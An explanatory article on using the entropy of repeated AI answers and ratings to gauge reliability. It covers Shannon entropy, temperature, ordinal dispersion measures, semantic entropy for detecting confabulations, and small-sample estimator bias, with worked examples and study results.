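# Entropy of repeated AI answers and ratings as a measure of reliability

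## What entropy measures in repeated answers and ratings

The entropy of an AI model's answers measures how much they vary when someone asks the model the same question many times. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally write with some randomness, so asking a question ten times may produce ten identical replies or a mixture. To calculate entropy, researchers count how often each different reply occurs, turn the counts into proportions, and apply a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. Entropy is 0 when every reply is the same and highest when all possible replies occur equally often. Researchers can calculate it the same way for ratings, when a model scores the same essay or chatbot reply repeatedly.

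Asking a model the same question several times can reveal variation that a single answer doesn't show. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. The model always gave the correct answer, John Astin, with randomness switched off, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy with it switched on. Someone who asks ten times may see both names, and then has some reason to trust the answer less than one that is the same all ten times. Ratings also vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges (language models used to score other work) rated each response ten times, and one score in five, often more, differed from the most frequent score for that response.

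### The answer distribution and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Together, the token probabilities determine how likely each complete answer is. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities of all complete answers to one prompt under fixed settings. Each reply, or each rating from an AI judge, is one draw from such a distribution. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) points out that a single rating is noisy and argues for using the mean of eight scores instead.

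Temperature controls how much randomness enters each draw. The model produces a raw score z for each token, and the software divides z by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). For example, if a one-token answer has two candidates with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, its entropy is 0.72 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 and the entropy falls to 0.32 bits. At 2, they become 0.67 and 0.33 and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits, although the model hasn't changed. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), and the entropy drops to zero apart from small numerical differences between runs. In longer answers, temperature acts on every token, so its effect on the final answer is harder to predict. An entropy figure is therefore almost impossible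 to interpret if it is published without the temperature.

### Shannon's formula and a worked example

If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, H, is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Some authors use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The surprise of an answer with probability p is −log₂ p, which is large for rare answers and zero for an answer that is certain. H is the average surprise of a reply. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

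Ten ratings of one essay on a scale from 1 to 5 might consist of six 4s, two 3s, one 5 and one 2. The proportions are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy terms, −p log₂ p, are 0.442, 0.464, 0.332 and 0.332, which add up to an entropy of 1.57 bits. The maximum on a five-point scale is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, which occurs when all five scores are equally frequent.

Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted to the effective number of categories, which is 2 raised to the power H. Here 2^1.57 is about 3, so the ratings are as spread out as if the judge had used three scores equally often. The judge used four different scores, but the effective number is lower because 5 and 2 each appeared only once.

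That calculation used the observed six in ten as the true probability of a 4, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses the same method on 16 sampled answers at a time and notes that it is biased for any finite sample. With few replies, the entropy estimate tends to be too low. Calculating entropy also requires deciding which replies count as the same. This is trivial for ratings, but with free text somebody has to decide that "John Astin" and "It was John Astin" are one answer. Entropy computed after grouping replies by meaning is called semantic entropy.

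### Order and the length of the scale

Shannon's formula ignores the order of the categories, so swapping the labels on the scores doesn't change H. That is appropriate for names of voice actors, but on a rating scale it loses information about how far apart the scores are. Five 1s and five 5s have an entropy of 1 bit, and so do five 3s and five 4s. Yet the first set is split between terrible and excellent, with a standard deviation of 2, while the scores in the second are at most one point apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

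The standard deviation treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which a rating scale does not guarantee. A measure that needs only the order is the dispersion index of the statistician Giuseppe Leti, which Bove, Conti and Marella (2019), in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement*, adapt to measure how far raters agree. Let F_k be the share of ratings at or below score k on a scale with K scores. Then

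D = 2 Σ F_k (1 − F_k), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

Each term corresponds to one gap between neighbouring scores. It is zero if all the ratings lie on one side of the gap and largest if half lie on each side, so ratings at opposite ends of the scale add to every term. D has a maximum of (K − 1)/2, reached when half the ratings are at each extreme (the maximum is slightly lower for an odd number of ratings). Dividing D by (K − 1)/2 gives an index d between 0 and 1. If the scores are numbered 1 to K, D equals the average absolute difference between two ratings drawn at random, with replacement, from the set.

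For the essay's ten ratings the cumulative shares are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, so D is 0.78 and d is 0.39.

| Ten ratings | Entropy (bits) | Standard deviation | Leti's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| six 4s, two 3s, one 5, one 2 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| five 1s, five 5s | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| five 3s, five 4s | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The essay's ratings have the highest entropy in the table but less than half the dispersion of the polarised set. Other ordinal measures would compare the sets differently. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the least total movement that would bring every opinion to a single point, which in the basic case is the mean absolute deviation about the median. On that measure, the essay's ratings and the set of 3s and 4s both score half a point per rating. No single number captures all these differences, and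 reporting entropy beside one ordinal measure requires nothing extra.

The maximum entropy also depends on the length of the scale. For a scale with K points it is log₂ K, which is 2.32 bits for five points, 3.32 for ten and 6.64 for a hundred. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) moved AI judges from a 5-point scale to a 100-point one because the short scale gave responses of different quality the same score. Entropies from the two scales are not directly comparable. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing H by log₂ K, which gives the essay a value of 0.68 on a range from 0 to 1.

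This normalisation only partly solves the problem. If a ten-point scale splits each score on a five-point scale into two neighbouring scores, and the judge uses both equally, entropy rises by exactly 1 bit and the normalised figure rises from 0.68 to 0.77, even though the judge's opinion of the essay has not changed. Ten ratings on a 100-point scale can include at most ten different scores, so their normalised entropy cannot exceed 0.5, however erratic the judge is. Free-text answers have no fixed number of options K, so their entropy cannot be normalised this way.

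### Resampling, rewording and switching models

All the spread discussed so far comes from resampling, or sending the same prompt again. A researcher could also reword the prompt without changing its meaning, or use a different model. Taparia and colleagues varied the wording, the sampling and the model one at a time, and computed semantic entropy for each set of answers. To vary the wording, they had another model write five paraphrases of each question and collected one greedy answer to each, which avoided sampling noise. To vary the sampling, they kept the wording fixed and drew five answers with different random seeds. To vary the model, they trained five slightly different versions of it, a milder change than switching to another company's model. The three values do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous question can also make resampled answers more varied.

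Resampling often accounts for the smaller part of the variation in output. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes about 41% of the variance in output quality to the choice of model, 36% to the prompt and 11% to resampling. For the number of ideas, the shares were 51%, 4% and 34%. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and for a trait such as integrity, only 13% of the variance came from differences between the texts. Nearly all the rest depended on which model did the scoring, though that share includes some noise. These are shares of variance, not entropy, and they depend heavily on the task and on how different the chosen prompts and models are.

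*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses an invented data set to show how agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability. The data set has 120 written requests by language learners, each scored five times by three models under four wordings of the same rubric. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a coefficient with a maximum of 1. When wording and model were also counted as possible sources of error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. Using five runs instead of one raised it to 0.78, while using one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real models. With real models too, lowering the temperature makes runs agree but does not reduce error from the wording or the model. According to *Hidden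 Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more runs and more wordings reduces the noise from each, but the effect of a fixed temperature or model remains unless the average also covers several temperatures or models.

Entropy has an exact rule for this kind of bookkeeping. Sort the replies into groups, for instance by wording, and pool them. Then

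entropy of the pool = average entropy within the groups + part due to differences between the groups

where the average weights each group by its share of the replies. Suppose a second wording of the essay prompt brings back six 2s, two 3s, one 1 and one 4. Each wording alone has 1.57 bits. The twenty pooled ratings have 1.96 bits, so 0.39 bits are due to wording. Information theorists call this last part the mutual information between answer and group, and it is the amount by which knowing the wording reduces, on average, one's uncertainty about the answer. It cannot be larger than log₂ of the number of groups, here 1 bit. Nor can it be negative. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this from the concavity of entropy: mixing several distributions evens them out, so the mixture has at least the average entropy of its ingredients.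 The weights matter, however. A plain average over groups of unequal size can produce a negative remainder, and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) avoids it by taking the same number of responses in each group.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the identity for paraphrased questions and calls the two parts sampling uncertainty and paraphrase uncertainty. Separating them requires several replies to each paraphrase. If each of six paraphrases gets only one reply, the entropy within each paraphrase is zero by construction, so all the sampling noise is counted as paraphrase uncertainty.

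Papers also call the two parts "aleatoric" (inherent in the question) and "epistemic" (due to ignorance), but they differ on which part is which. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two conventions. If the groups are different models, the part between groups is epistemic, because the models disagree. If the groups are different readings of an ambiguous question, the part between groups is aleatoric and the part within each reading is epistemic. Cox and colleagues group by paraphrase and call the part between groups epistemic. Stating what the groups were is safer than relying on these labels.

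### Reading token probabilities instead of asking again

Some software exposes a model's token probabilities. A single call can then give the probability of each possible score at the point where an AI judge is about to write one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes-or-no verdicts, dividing the total probability of all tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no together. A single sampled verdict would show only yes or no, without this probability.

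For a judge that writes its score immediately, the score-token probabilities are the answer distribution itself, free of sampling error. For a judge that reasons first, they depend on that reasoning, and another run might have reasoned differently. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, read score probabilities from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with and without a brief explanation before the score. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. The identity above helps to interpret this difference if each line of reasoning is treated as a group. Score probabilities read after one line of reasoning then give the entropy within that group but don't measure the differences between groups.

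The probabilities at the token that states a model's answer can miss almost all of the uncertainty in that answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) recorded these probabilities while running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. On the 69 questions held back for this test, in runs that contradicted the model's own most common answer, the median odds for the chosen letter over its nearest rival were still at least 780 million to one. Almost no uncertainty is left by the time the model writes the letter, even though the letter changes from run to run. Bahuguna infers, but did not directly observe, that the variation comes from which chain of reasoning the model writes.

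Token entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, differs from the entropy of whole answers, even when averaged over the full text. Bahuguna's responses were about 602 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. The average token entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole text, 0.2237 over everything except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer token, so the overall average measured how predictable the prose was. Researchers can still use the entropy of answers to track uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) stops the reasoning after each step, samples five completions from that point, and calculates the entropy of the five final answers.

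### Testing entropy against right and wrong answers

Computing entropy does not require knowing the right answer. If eight of ten replies name John Astin and two name Ted Cassidy, H is 0.72 bits, and swapping the two names gives the same value. Researchers can therefore use entropy where no answer key exists, but to find out whether high entropy is linked to error, they have to test it on questions whose answers they know. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster*. Ten such replies have an entropy of zero, although they are wrong according to the answer key of Taparia and colleagues.

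The usual measure for the check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 1.5, 0.9 and 0 bits, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0. Of the six possible pairs, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in four and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. It falls short of 1 only because one wrong answer has an entropy of 0. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it is the same whether entropy is in bits or nats.

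In tests by Taparia and colleagues on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the entropy of five resampled replies had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama 3 8B and 0.64 for Gemma 3 27B. Entropy across paraphrases did better for Gemma, at 0.76. Disagreement among the retrained versions was no better than chance, at 0.50 for both models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the entropy of resampled replies had an AUROC of 0.38 for Gemma, which means that right answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones. That figure deserves less weight because the researchers graded answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference text, which is a loose test for arithmetic.

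An AUROC below 0.5 can also result from entering a signal the wrong way round, which turns 0.72 into 0.28, as Althoubi (2026) warns in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. But the relationship itself can also reverse. In the same study, higher probabilities on Qwen3-8B's answer tokens were associated with correct answers when the model's reasoning mode was off and with errors when it was on, with the same weights.

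Calibration is a separate property. It is how closely, over many questions, a model's stated or measured confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Cox and colleagues, however, use the word for what their AUROC measures.

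## Catching invented facts by the entropy of meanings

Researchers use semantic entropy, the entropy of answers grouped by meaning, mainly to detect invented facts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method in current use, which revises a version from 2023. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares detectors of false output, still uses the same grouping rule and entropy calculation.

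People call almost any false statement by a language model a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues target only confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer may change with the random seed. For example, when given identical instructions, one model sometimes named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. Other false answers come back every time, perhaps because the training data contained a common misconception or the model's reasoning has a systematic flaw. The paper excludes these, along with falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward. They have different causes, and resampling cannot reveal an error that is the same every time.

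### From ten answers to one entropy value

The researchers first sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1, with very unlikely tokens cut off. They also draw one answer at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and grade only that one as right or wrong. The entropy is therefore a property of the question, and they test whether it predicts an error in a separate answer.

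The next step is to group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if, given the question, each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be too. The question is needed because "Paris" is not a claim by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

A second language model judges entailment. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a relatively small model specialised for this task, and several general chat models. For one-sentence answers they chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the two entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. The software then assigns each group a probability, computes the entropy across the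 groups, and flags the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

### Sequence probabilities or counts

The main version of the method takes each group's probability from the model's token probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer 0.12. To stop length from dominating the result, the researchers average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers an adjusted probability of 0.9. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. They then add the adjusted probabilities within each group and divide by the total for all groups. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares.

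The other version, discrete semantic entropy, uses only counts. A group's probability is its share of the sampled answers, so a group with six of the ten answers has a probability of 0.6. This is the plug-in estimate applied to meanings, and with only ten answers it tends to underestimate the entropy. Discrete semantic entropy works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable, as GPT-4's were when the researchers ran their experiments.

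Suppose three sampled answers have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first two mean the same thing. Their group totals 1.1, which is more than 1, so each group's total must be divided by the overall total of 1.4 to give a probability. The shares are then 0.79 and 0.21, and the entropy is 0.75 bits. Counting the answers instead gives shares of two thirds and one third, and an entropy of 0.92 bits. In the experiments, both versions detected errors about equally well. The counts are easier to interpret because they directly estimate how often the model gives each meaning, while the length adjustment distorts those probabilities.

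The 2023 version estimated entropy differently, by averaging the log-probabilities of the samples without weighting them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the research group, OATML, reports that weighting them by probability gave much better results, although both formulas should have the same expected value.

### How the grouping rule changes the number

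The *Nature* paper prints three of the resampled answers that Llama 2 Chat 70B, Meta's largest chat model of 2023, gave to each of several questions. These are enough to show how the grouping rule works.

When asked for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids, the model answered once that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, once that it inhibits an enzyme involved in meiosis, and once that it regulates fat metabolism in the liver. These answers have three different meanings, so the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, and the method correctly flagged a confabulation. When asked which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to, the model named the industrial sector in three differently worded sentences. Counting distinct wordings would again give 1.58 bits, but grouping by meaning gives 0.

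The method failed on a question about when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. Two of the answers gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the rule put them in separate groups and the method wrongly flagged the question. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overly sensitive grouping and note that in some contexts it would matter whether an answer gave the exact day or only the year.

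For longer texts, the paper uses a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would have put the BSkyB dates together. Calculated from the counts, the three sets of answers have these entropies:

| Question | Identical wording (bits) | Mutual entailment (bits) | Looser rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of STARD10 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
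| Sector of construction | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| BSkyB launch date | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

The looser rule's result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the three answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both full dates match it and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" contradicts it and starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. Mutual entailment avoids this problem as long as the model that judges entailment is consistent.

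Grouping can also be too coarse. In one case OATML describes, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. If half the replies gave each answer, the entropy should be 1 bit, but merging them gives 0 and hides the disagreement. OATML therefore recommends checking real examples before relying on the method.

Researchers have since adapted the rule to other kinds of output. For computer code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) uses symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once, to group programs by what they do when run. To check a single claim, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) samples 25 texts and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. With only three groups, the entropy cannot exceed 1.58 bits. It is 0 whether all 25 texts support the claim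 or all 25 contradict it, so users of this version should also check which group is largest.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic word problems). They gave 400 test questions from each set to six open models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Some sets include background passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 graded the models' one-sentence answers by comparing them with reference answers.

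Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

The comparison with entropy over wordings is the most informative because both methods start from the same sampled answers and token probabilities, so the improvement of about 0.10 comes from grouping by meaning. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all model families and sizes.

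The researchers asked a model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". The prompt included the answer, other answers the model had sampled, and up to 20 solved examples. The trained classifier instead predicted errors from the model's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It did worse still when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no examples of right and wrong answers.

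The paper describes its results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the test also includes consistent errors, which the method isn't designed to catch. The researchers also conclude that confabulations were a principal type of error, since the classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it could in theory learn to recognise other types. This second argument is weaker, as the classifier had only 400 training examples per question set and may have done badly for that reason. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that a similar classifier beat semantic entropy on one of four, Qwen3 4B, by 0.888 to 0.844.

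### Refusing the questions with the highest entropy

A system can use semantic entropy to decide which questions not to answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the 20 questions with the highest entropy include 16 of its 40 errors. If it refuses those 20, it gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. Refusing 20 questions at random would on average leave accuracy at 60%, and a perfect detector, which would pick only questions the model gets wrong, would raise it to 75%.

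Farquhar and colleagues call accuracy on the remaining questions "rejection accuracy". They calculate it for every possible share of refused questions and summarise the results as the area under the curve. Semantic entropy had the best average on this measure too. The area also depends on the model's baseline accuracy, so it is better for comparing detectors on one model than for comparing models.

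Refusing high-entropy questions can work well on average without achieving a low error rate. When Phillips and colleagues tested this method with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the system had to refuse nearly every question to bring the error rate down to 15%, because some wrong answers had very low entropy and were among the last to be refused. Adding a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers lowered the achievable error rate. The combination also worked better than entropy alone in most of their tests, but on the hardest set of medical questions it did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate.

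### Checking the claims in a biography

Two versions of a biography may differ because one covers family first and the other covers work, which has no bearing on whether the facts are right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore applied semantic entropy to the individual claims in longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split these into 150 factual claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them to be wrong.

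For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, in as few words as possible and without seeing the claim. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the entropy over the six questions. This took 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for all 150 claims. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum, because repeated refusals could otherwise have counted as agreement.

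Discrete semantic entropy detected wrong claims better than two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. One of these, which also showed GPT-4 the resampled answers, was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims. The main source of error was the automatically written questions, which sometimes missed the point of a claim. The test was small, with 45 wrong claims.

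### Newer models, harder tasks and other languages

Later tests on trivia mostly match or exceed the 2024 average, but results for arithmetic and biographies are lower. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared 16 methods on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 1,000 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and a set of biographies. Phillips and colleagues tested four small models on TriviaQA. The AUROC values for semantic entropy were:

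| Model | Trivia | Arithmetic | Biographies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 | Kang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | Kang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | – | – | Phillips and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | – | – | Phillips and colleagues |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | – | – | Phillips and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | – | – | Phillips and colleagues |

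Gemma's result is the lowest for trivia, and the larger Gemma 3 27B did even worse in the tests by Taparia and colleagues. How well the method works clearly depends on the model, and it does not necessarily work better with a bigger one. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

The advantage over simpler methods has also narrowed. On arithmetic, asking GPT-4o-mini whether its answer was true scored 0.833, against 0.735 for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had anticipated something like this, noting that the same approach seemed to improve with model size. On biographies, asking GPT-4o-mini to state its confidence as a number scored 0.717, against 0.681 for semantic entropy. But stated confidence scored only 0.652 on arithmetic, so neither it nor semantic entropy was better on both tasks.

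Two tests in 2026 had much worse results. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825 in its best run. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) took five answers to each question from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct responses than for wrong ones. The test was small, with 50 questions in each of three subject areas, and error rates differed 37-fold between the areas. If answers vary most in an area where the model makes few mistakes, pooling the areas can make entropy look higher for correct answers even when it is higher for wrong answers within each area.

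The method also works less well in some languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and put them to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, the average AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.71 in English to 0.64 in German and 0.59 in Urdu. The models' accuracy fell far more, from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu. On questions about official languages, the AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in all five languages.

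Datta and colleagues used a different grouping rule for these figures. A multilingual model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough. They chose the similarity cut-off after native speakers had reviewed it. Their automatic grading was less reliable outside English, where it often marked correct answers as wrong because of spelling variants. Such errors would tend to pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so part of the decline may not be due to semantic entropy. Classifiers that used the models' internal states did better, averaging 0.79 in English and 0.70 in Urdu on the questions about capitals.

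Semantic entropy can also reflect uncertainty from outside the model. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to an agent that searches the web before answering. The agent's answers may vary because the model lacks knowledge, the search found too little, or the sources conflict. The entropy value alone does not separate these causes.

### Cheaper substitutes

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, since the system has to generate several answers and compare them. The simplest way to reduce the computation is to generate fewer answers, and the group considers about five to be plenty. Datta and colleagues found almost no change in AUROC between 10, 15 and 20 answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) replaces the usual estimate with a Bayesian one that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same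 detection performance.

Once trained, a semantic entropy probe predicts whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low without resampling. To train one, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, record the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers, as it writes one answer to a question. They then sample ten more answers, compute their discrete semantic entropy and label the question "high" or "low". They choose the cut-off that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible. After repeating this for many questions, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state. Training requires no answer key because the labels come from variation in the model's own answers. For a new question, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the hidden state just before the model starts writing.

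The probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. On BioASQ, they may have succeeded partly by recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy. A separate check suggests that the probes also track uncertainty about content. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell by 73%. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages.

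Kossen and colleagues compared how well their probes and classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers could detect wrong answers. The two did about equally well on familiar kinds of questions. On question sets that neither had seen in training, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher in AUROC on average (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and the length of its answers. They still did not do as well as semantic entropy computed from ten answers. Because the probes take little computation, a system could use them as a first check and reserve full sampling for questions where a mistake would be serious.

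Other substitutes use token entropy. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, take the average and the highest token entropy in one answer and compare them with those in a reference collection of correct answers. If F(x) is the share of tokens in the reference collection with an entropy of x or less, the score is

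√(F(average token entropy) × F(highest token entropy))

An answer scores close to 1 if both values are unusually high. If F is 0.64 for the average and 1 for the maximum, the score is 0.8. In tests of ten models, including GPT-4.1, on each of eight question sets, the score performed about as well as methods that sample several answers, with no statistically significant difference. The tests capped answers at 256 tokens or fewer. The result may not hold for models that reason at length, because Bahuguna's measurements showed that average token entropy in such text mostly reflects how predictable the prose is.

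Token entropy can also miss uncertainty in very short answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question put to Qwen 0.5B, a very small model. The token entropy of its answer, D, was 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. This was above the chosen threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly. However, the two measurements probably used different settings, because with the same prompt and temperature, a letter with a probability close to 1 would have appeared in nearly every sample.

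Measuring only the entropy of the first token takes even less computation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares this measure with a hidden-state probe that predicts whether at least one of six answers will be correct. On that task, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 for a Llama model and by 0.11 for a Gemma model. For a Qwen model the two were nearly equal, with 0.877 for the probe and 0.879 for the entropy. First-token entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe.

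## Estimating entropy from ten ratings or fewer

Studies of repeated answers often use about ten replies per question, and some use five or three. With so few replies, the plug-in estimate of entropy, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, is too low on average. The same problem arises when counting species or patterns of nerve signals, and statisticians have proposed many corrections. *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems* reviews 21 estimators.

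### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Suppose an AI judge gives an essay a 4 half the time and a 5 half the time, so its ratings have an entropy of 1 bit. If we collect two ratings, they differ half the time, which gives a plug-in estimate of 1 bit, and match the other half, which gives an estimate of 0. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, half the true value.

When both ratings are 4s, the plug-in estimate assigns a 5 zero probability. The missing mass is the total probability of the possible answers that did not appear in the sample, which is 0.5 here. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) identifies unseen answers as the main source of bias when data are scarce.

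Some bias remains even when every answer has appeared. With ten ratings, this judge almost always uses both scores, but the average plug-in estimate is only 0.92 bits. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the general reason. Observed frequencies are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, meaning its graph curves downwards. An error that makes the frequencies less even therefore lowers the entropy by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it.

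The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average, and the bias can be larger when there are more possible answers per draw. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives an upper limit of ln(1 + (S − 1)/n) nats for this bias, where S is the number of possible answers and n is the number of draws. The limit is 0.49 bits for ten ratings on a five-point scale, 1.22 bits for three ratings on the same scale, and 3.45 bits for ten ratings on a 100-point scale. The bias is much smaller than these limits for a judge that nearly always gives the same score.

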